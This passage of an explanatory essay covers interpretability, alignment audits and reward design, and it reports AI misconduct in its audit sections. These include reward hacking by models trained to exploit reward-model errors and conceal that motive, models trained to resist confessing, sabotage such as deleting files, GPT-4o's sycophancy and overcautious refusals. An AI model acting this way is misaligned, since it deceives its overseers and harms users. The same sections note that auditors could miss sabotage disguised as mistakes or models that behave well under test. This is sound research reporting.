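In a later experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to do something closer to their own work, diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Some cases included predictions from deliberately biased AI models, such as one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. When the clinicians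 also saw images showing that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

### The case for using only readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that better explanations would not solve the problem. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which those are.

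Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past offences, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In her best-known example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. She expects more such cases because, when a data set allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This variety makes test scores uninformative about what a model has learned, but Rudin also sees it as a reason to look for a model that people can read.

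One reply is that people often rely on things they don't understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability can matter more than an explanation. This standard is demanding. The pneumonia network was accurate on the hospitals' records, and only a study of what happened when doctors followed its advice would have revealed the danger.

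The other, practical reply is that readable models don't suit every task. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels, which mean nothing individually, and nobody has built a readable model that can do the work of a large language model. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more effort to build, and she argues for them in high-stakes decisions where they perform as well as black boxes. Her argument is persuasive for hospital records and credit files, where a team that chooses a black box should have to show what it gains, but it doesn't help someone who has to inspect a coding assistant.

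### A blind search for a hidden objective

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a language model pursues an objective that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind game that tested the idea. One group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it.

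One group of researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five as well. The only link between the 52 behaviours was that the model had been told reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had learned to seek high scores in general. They also trained it to hide this motive.

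All four teams could question the model, and three also had a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

Auditors found many oddities by talking with the model, but no clear cause. When they wrote the opening of a private note for the model and let it continue, it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models. The teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the 52 errors, because they could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

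The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and then traced one of them to the documents about reward models.

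Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence located the same documents equally well, although the autoencoder had seemed to extract a secret from inside the model. The autoencoder did better when the auditor began with a symptom, such as an omelette recipe that contained chocolate. Searching the data with that recipe found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about errors in reward models. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

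Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real model's training data may not contain documents that explain its fault. The teams also knew that something was wrong, and the game included no sound model to test whether they would wrongly accuse one.

A replication on an open model suggests that some techniques are fragile. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same objective and trained it more thoroughly to resist questioning. One technique from the original study, which had the model continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, had exposed the secret in 11.4% of samples from the original model but almost never worked on the new one. The researchers did find an internal feature that became active just as the model exploited a supposed error. It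 also responded to chemistry and other technical topics, and because the researchers didn't run an auditing game, they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised what it meant.

### How often audits succeed

Testing a single model with a single fault can't give a detection rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that only appears to solve an impossible problem. They trained half of the models on documents about the behaviour and half on example conversations. They also used two methods to discourage the models from confessing, one of which explicitly penalised confessions.

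The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
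| Continuing an answer whose opening the auditor supplies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools depend on a helper model that generates varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

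Results also varied with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which learned from documents and had weaker training not to confess, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had stronger training not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a real model with an unintended objective, so the headline figure of 58% could be far too optimistic.

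Sometimes a tool revealed the evidence but the agent didn't understand it. In the models that faked solutions to coding problems, a sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features about the format of test inputs and outputs, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's transcripts also misled the agent. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it tested ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, and in these runs it questioned the model only about a third as often as in runs without Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as agents improve.

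AuditBench counts an agent as successful even if it makes nine false accusations alongside one correct guess, and every model in the benchmark has something to find. A separate test at Anthropic also included harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's internal work, for example by deleting files or breaking code. They added two harmless versions and asked a researcher to identify the saboteurs in two hours. For each model, he had a report and scores from an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 test conversations.

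He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both harmless models. The result is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish an error rate. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one who wrongly accuses 78% of harmless models would still clear both about 5% of the time.

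The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the averages didn't separate them from the two subtler saboteurs. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

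None of the sabotaging models had learned to conceal what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect inspection to be much harder when a model makes its sabotage look like honest mistakes, or behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### Recovering the learned reward

Another approach is to work backwards from a model's behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning. If training raises reward while penalising movement away from the original model, the reward R for answer y to prompt x satisfies

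R(x, y) = β log[π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π is the probability that the model gives the answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If training makes one answer eight times as likely and leaves the probability of another unchanged, the recovered reward for the first is higher than for the second by β log 8, or about 2.1β.

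In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original. The network's score for an answer serves as the recovered reward. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with five known reward models, so they could check the results. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum.)

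The researchers then split the recovered reward into features with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that contributed unusually much to answers they knew to be hacked. For a reward that favoured long answers, these features included repetition, padding and needless caveats. Across three kinds of reward hacking, the features scored a hacked answer above a clean one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the model's ordinary reward. The researchers could also edit the recovered reward. When they retrained an overcautious model with a penalty on the suspect features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

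The inspector needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a type of hacking to find these features. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against hacking that nobody has anticipated. They also note that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the method, like a test score, can't determine which of them the model learned.

### Finding a problem and confirming one

Reading an additive model comes closest to finding a problem that nobody suspected, because its graphs serve as a list of things to check. In the pneumonia case, someone who goes through every graph will reach the one for asthma even if she has never wondered about it. She still needs medical knowledge to recognise that the graph is wrong, and the graphs don't cover anything the model leaves out.

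The post hoc explanations in these experiments were better at confirming a suspicion than at finding a signal nobody suspected. To use TCAV, an inspector has to name a concept, and to use highlighting methods, they need an image that contains the suspect signal. Because these methods also give false alarms, even a confirmed suspicion needs another test, such as removing the tag to see whether the prediction changes.

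Audits can find unexpected problems. The AuditBench agent knew there was a hidden behaviour and often found it without a hint about what it was. Anthropic's researcher had a narrower task because he knew he was looking for sabotage. A narrow question often helps. Obermeyer and colleagues began with a specific question about race, and comparing illness at equal scores gave them a much clearer answer than most open-ended searches give.

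False alarms are also a bigger problem in open-ended searches. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 models have a wrong objective, and an audit flags 58% of them but also 10% of the sound ones. It would flag about six models with a wrong objective and 99 sound ones, so about one flag in 18 would be correct. Developers could still use such an audit to decide which models to examine more closely, but they couldn't treat a flag as proof.

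A clean result is also hard to interpret without a reliable detection rate. Anthropic's own pre-release audits gave no sign of the severe misbehaviour that later appeared in its models' cybersecurity incidents. To measure the rates of both missed problems and false alarms, researchers would need a much larger blind test that included many sound models, and auditors who didn't know whether there was anything to find.

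## How several goals become one score

Designers can state every goal and measure each one well, but still get a model they did not want. Training usually needs a single number, so they have to combine the goals, and how they do so determines how much gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another.

Some comparisons don't need that choice. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If fᵢ(x) is how well option x does on goal i, then x dominates y when

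fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for at least one i

In the invented cholesterol example, neither treatment dominates the other, because the stronger one lowers LDL more (50% against 40%) but more patients stay on the milder one (80% against 50%). If a third treatment lowered LDL by 30% and 80% of patients stayed on it, the milder treatment would dominate it, because the milder one lowers LDL more and the same share of patients stay on both. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other available option dominates.

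People who care only about these two goals can agree to drop the third treatment, but they may still disagree about the other two. A computer needs a rule to choose between them. Scalarisation supplies one by combining several objectives into one number, usually with a weighted sum:

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_k f_k(x)

The weights w are normally positive and often add up to one. The system picks the option with the highest S. With positive weights, it never picks a dominated option, because the option that dominates it would have a higher score.

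In reinforcement learning, each goal is a separate reward that a model collects as it acts. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that maximising a fixed weighted sum of the reward totals is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the single reward w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m, so developers can use standard algorithms unchanged. But the algorithm receives only the sum, so it cannot distinguish an answer that does fairly well on every goal from one with the same sum that does very well on one goal and badly on another.

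### Weights as exchange rates

A weighted sum stays the same if a loss of one unit on goal 1 comes with a gain of w₁/w₂ units on goal 2. The weights therefore set a fixed exchange rate between the goals, regardless of how much of each the model already achieves. X's feed used such a rate to weigh predicted replies against predicted likes.

The rate also depends on the units. Suppose the designers of the cholesterol system give both goals a weight of 1. If they record adherence as a fraction, the stronger treatment scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5 and the milder one 40 + 0.8 = 40.8, so the system recommends the stronger. If they record adherence as a percentage, the scores are 100 and 120, and it recommends the milder.

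A common fix is to rescale each goal so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The two treatments then tie, because each is best on one goal and worst on the other. But this makes the result depend on the range of the options. If someone adds the third treatment, which nobody would choose, the worst LDL reduction is now 30%, so the milder treatment's 40% scores 0.5 instead of 0 and its total rises to 1.5. The stronger treatment stays at 1, so the two no longer tie.

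Developers of language models face the same difficulty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a single reward can represent correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference together only if developers reduce them to a weighted sum. They must then keep any one component from dominating the gradient, the signal that determines how training adjusts the model. If format scores vary widely from answer to answer and safety scores barely vary, format will determine most of the adjustment even when the two weights are equal.

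The weights are often simple. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) lists its formulas for six sets of tasks, and four of them are plain averages. For programming tasks, the average is the share of tests passed, so a program that fails one test in ten gets 0.9 even if that failure makes it useless. For one set of multi-step questions, the formula adds four step scores to three times the answer score, then divides by seven. A response with every step right but the wrong answer would get 4/7, while one with the right answer but no correct steps would get 3/7. Someone who cares only about the answer would prefer the second response.

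Sometimes nobody writes the weights down. When people compare answers to train a reward model, each person has to weigh accuracy against tone in their head. According to *LEMUR* (2026), reducing these comparisons to one number can conflate distinct criteria. The score still weights accuracy against tone, but those weights depend on who made the comparisons and what they happened to notice.

### A compromise that no weights select

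Suppose a team rates three versions of an assistant from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and on caution. Version A answers everything, including dangerous requests, and gets (10, 0). Version B refuses everything and gets (0, 10). Version C gets (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

If helpfulness has weight w and caution has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 whatever the weights. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores at least 5, and C never has the highest score.

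A small change in the weight w can also reverse the choice. At w = 0.49, B, which refuses everything, wins by 5.1 to 4.9. At w = 0.51, A, which refuses nothing, wins by the same margin.

C never wins because of where it lies on a graph of the two scores. At every point on the straight line from A to B, the scores add up to 10. C's add up to only 8, so it lies below the line, in a concave region of the front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours options in such regions. If C were (6, 6), it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

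Other rules can reach C. One is to compare each option with an ideal point z, here (10, 10), and minimise the largest shortfall:

choose x to minimise max over i of [zᵢ − fᵢ(x)]

A and B each fall short by 10 on one goal, while C falls short by 6 on both, so this rule selects C. The rule counts only each option's larger shortfall, so an option at (9, 4) would tie with C despite being much more helpful and just as cautious. Designers need a further rule to break such ties, and they still have to put helpfulness and caution on a common scale before comparing shortfalls.

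A designer who wants a balanced model may set both weights to 0.5. Equal weights make one point of helpfulness worth one point of caution, but they do not favor a model with similar amounts of each, and here the two extremes tie. She might then train the assistant a hundred times with different weights, get A or B every time, and conclude that no compromise exists, even though C was available and her method could not select it.

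She should also decide whether she wants balance in each answer or only on average. An assistant that behaves like A half the time and like B the other half averages (5, 5), which beats C on both goals. But it would give dangerous help to half the people who asked for it and refuse half the harmless requests.

### Floors instead of weights

Designers can also maximise one goal subject to a floor on another:

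maximise f₁(x) subject to f₂(x) ≥ c

If the team maximises helpfulness and requires a caution score of at least 3, it rules out A and selects C over B. Floors like this suit goals that people think of as requirements, and with a floor the team doesn't have to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of caution is worth.

A floor still implies an exchange rate between caution and helpfulness. A caution floor of 4 selects C, but a floor of 4.1 selects B, so raising the floor by a tenth of a point loses four points of helpfulness. That loss isn't visible from the requirement "caution of at least 4.1" alone. To find it, the team has to move the floor up and down and record how much helpfulness changes each time.

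A floor also gives no credit for doing better than the minimum. With a caution floor of 4, an assistant that scores 4.1 on helpfulness and 4 on caution beats one that scores 4 on helpfulness and 9 on caution, although most people would give up a tenth of a point of helpfulness for five points of caution. If no version reaches the floor, someone has to decide what to relax. A floor on the average can also allow terrible results in individual cases. For example, the assistant that alternates between A and B would pass with an average caution of 5.

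A stricter approach, called a lexicographic rule, ranks the goals, compares options on the most important one, and uses the next one only to break ties. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a reward based on this rule to train a language model that proposes scientific ideas. Each idea is scored on a nine-item checklist with five primary items, such as feasibility and risk. If an idea meets at least four of the primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets out of all nine, which gives the model more feedback early in training.

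The printed formula can undermine this priority. If each item counts 1 when met and 0 when missed, an idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while one that meets only three of them plus the four secondary items gets 7. The highest possible reward goes to an idea that misses two primary items. Readers can find this by working through a few cases, but they would not expect it from a rule described as a strict hierarchy.

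### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combines weighted reward signals in training and uses some safety tests as floors, so failing one blocks a release. Neither the weights nor the floors prevented the problems with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

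The fullest public account of how several goals are combined is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each of the model's answers with several reward signals. These cover, among other things, whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, but it did not publish the weights.

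The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial individually. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks the new signal likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. The account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it does not show how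 much each change contributed.

The explanation is at least consistent with how weighted sums behave. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 10 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each reduce that lead by 6 points. A team that tests either change alone sees no harm, because the honest answer is still ahead by 4 points. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 2, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments independently and then combined them. It evaluated the combined model before launch, but those tests missed the problem too.

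The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company had added users' approval to the reward and then checked the result with a similar measure, so a model that had learned to flatter people could do well on both.

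Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophantic behaviour. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

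The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI proposed two kinds of fix. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which amounts to changing how much each goal counts toward the score. The later account adds something closer to a minimum standard. OpenAI would treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy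 to its release process. The minimum standard is probably the more important fix, because good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing it, but it protects only against faults that someone tests for or notices.

### Can one reward express every goal?

Neither repair settles whether a single reward, with the right signals and weights, could express everything OpenAI wanted. Researchers had been debating the general question since well before the update. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, plan, and persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues discuss conflicting goals only briefly. They write that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives,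 and they treat learning with several objectives as a specialised case of a more general problem.

Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also cover single rewards, but not the reverse. They accept that one reward may be enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they object that, for conflicting goals, weighted sums cannot reach concave parts of the Pareto front, and a single number cannot represent a lexicographic ordering. They add that a model trained on a separate reward for each goal can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, whereas one trained only on the total has to learn again.

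The two papers partly address different claims. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward. They distinguish it from the older "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of their co-authors, which is that rewards can express all goals. A robot might become very intelligent by pursuing cleanliness even if no reward could express everything its owner wants.

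Vamplew and colleagues' objection to weighted sums also does not apply to every single-number score. The largest shortfall is a single number, and minimising it selects C. A grader could also score each answer by the lower of its ratings for helpfulness and caution. If every answer from C gets 4 on both, C earns an average reward of 4, while A and B earn 0. This is an ordinary reward that any standard algorithm can maximise. A lexicographic rule also fits into one number if both ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, because 11 times the first rating plus the second always gives the first goal priority. It does not fit when the ratings can take any value in a range, as Vamplew and colleagues claim.

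Harder cases arise when a goal concerns a whole course of behaviour. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should switch on the light in exactly one of them. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, so the robot's total is one number for what it does in the first room plus another for what it does in the second. Writing V for the total,

V(on, off) + V(off, on) = V(on, on) + V(off, off)

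If both wanted plans scored higher than both others, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks of this general kind have no suitable Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms that identify them. The problem with the lights is easy to fix by including in the robot's description of its situation whether it has already switched on a light.

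In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and show that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
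- Transitivity: preferences do not go in circles.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third option.
- Continuity: if someone ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same experience before two histories changes the strength of the preference between them only by a fixed discount factor.

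Having several goals does not by itself break these conditions, but requiring a minimum average on one of them can. If the team choosing among the three assistants requires an average caution of at least 4, it prefers C to A, because C meets the minimum and A doesn't. When each is mixed half and half with B, the mixture with C averages (2, 7) and the mixture with A averages (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the minimum, so the team now prefers the one with A, which is more helpful. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can reproduce the team's preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

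Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one Markov reward can rank every policy in the same order as a rule that combines several expected totals only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes floors, lexicographic rules and maximising the worse of two totals. Assistants A and B illustrate the last case. The worse of the two averages is 0 for each assistant alone but 5 for a half-and-half mixture of them, so this rule ranks the mixture first. But any expected reward puts the mixture exactly midway between A and B, so it cannot rank the mixture above both.

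That result is less restrictive than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate also show that designers can make any deterministic policy that doesn't change over time the best one under some Markov reward. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in complex settings rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Designers who already know which policy they want also have little need for a reward to find it.

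Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that several Markov rewards together can express strictly more than a single reward can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Miura also showed that some tasks cannot be expressed even with several rewards.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem of Bowling and colleagues and ask which biological goals fall outside it. Hunger and thirst can share one reward, even if their relative importance changes with circumstances, because the description of the situation can include those circumstances. The difficulty they identify is that an animal dies if certain quantities leave a safe range, so it has to keep them within limits instead of maximising a total. They also argue that some outcomes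 have no ranking, as with grass and grasshoppers, which succeed in different ways. A weighted sum would still rank them, and anyone who saw only the scores might think the ranking was meaningful.

Most current systems use weighted sums, so someone has to choose the weights. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that in public institutions this is a political decision, and that data scientists should present the options and their consequences and leave the choice to the stakeholders. Vamplew and colleagues give a related reason to keep the goals separate. A system with one reward can explain an action only by describing the situation it perceived and reporting that the action maximised its reward. With separate scores, it can also report which trade-off it made and what a different trade-off would have produced. At equal weights, assistants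 A and B both total 5, and only the separate scores show which one refuses every request.

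## Which conflicts between goals are unavoidable

Before people argue about how to weigh two goals, they need to know whether the goals really conflict. Some goals contradict each other mathematically, so no model can meet them all. Others conflict only for a particular data set or training method, and a better one may remove most of the problem. Compatible goals can also appear to conflict because someone has measured one of them badly.

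### Fairness measures that contradict each other

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of defendants rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

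Both claims were true of the same data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both must make errors at different rates. Her proof uses four quantities, calculated separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
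- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend despite a low-risk rating, out of all who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people with a high-risk rating among those who do not reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly gives p(1 − FNR)N of them a high-risk rating. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong high-risk ratings, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

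FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, the last two terms are the same too. The first term still depends on the base rate, so the false positive rates have to differ. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
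| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

If a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, people who would not reoffend would serve an extra 2.4 months on average in the first group and 0.6 months in the second.

Designers can choose which equality to give up. They could cut the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keep its PPV at 0.8, but the tool would then identify only 100 of the 500 people who reoffend. Or they could accept different PPVs. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, 94% of people rated high-risk in the first group would reoffend, compared with 80% in the second. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPVs differ may be the best choice, at least in some cases.

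Alexandra Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Of these, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a risk score had the same positive predictive value (PPV, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend) and the same false negative rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. To equalise the false positive rates without changing the PPV, the COMPAS risk score would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

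*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions on scores that are probabilities. The first, calibration within groups, means that in each group, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the data allow perfect prediction.

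A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p = px + (1 − p)y

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of p. That is possible only if prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, although a judge couldn't use that score to tell individuals apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can approximately meet the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

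Chouldechova's formula has another exception. If everyone with a high-risk rating reoffends, both groups have a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of zero, whatever their base rates. But if such a tool missed half of the people who reoffend in each group of the invented example, 33% of people with a low-risk rating would reoffend in the first group and 11% in the second. Calibration rules out this difference because it applies to low scores as well as high ones.

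These results hold for any scoring method, including human judgement, and more data cannot change them as long as the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. But the conflict may be small. If the base rates in the invented example were 50% and 48%, the false positive rates would be 20% and 18.5%.

### Privacy, accuracy and equal treatment

Researchers have measured both of the privacy conflicts that Doshi-Velez and Kim mention, with prediction quality and with non-discrimination, mostly using differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that no single person's record has much effect on the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible models,

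Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, someone who studies the model can learn little about whether a particular person's record was in the data. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm calculates a separate gradient for each training example and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. This is called clipping, and it limits how much one person can contribute. The algorithm then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to hide what remains of each person's contribution, and uses the result to adjust the model.

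In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that the accuracy lost to differential privacy can fall mainly on small groups. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, which were still common. With differential privacy at an ε of 6.23, it recognised only 77% of 8s but 98% of 2s.

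Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. The rare 8s produced much larger gradients than the other digits, and clipping removed most of their length. The noise was then about as large as what was left, and the network could not learn enough from the few 8s it saw. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

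Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found larger losses for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for African-American English in judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Both groups were rare in the training data. But rarity alone did not explain the losses, because the private model still classified reptiles well in a set of nature photographs where they were relatively rare.

Later work found that the damage varies with the data set and the metric. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private and ordinary training on six data sets. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six, but it significantly widened the accuracy gap between the compared groups on only four. On an income data set, the gap between men and women widened in accuracy but not in AUC.

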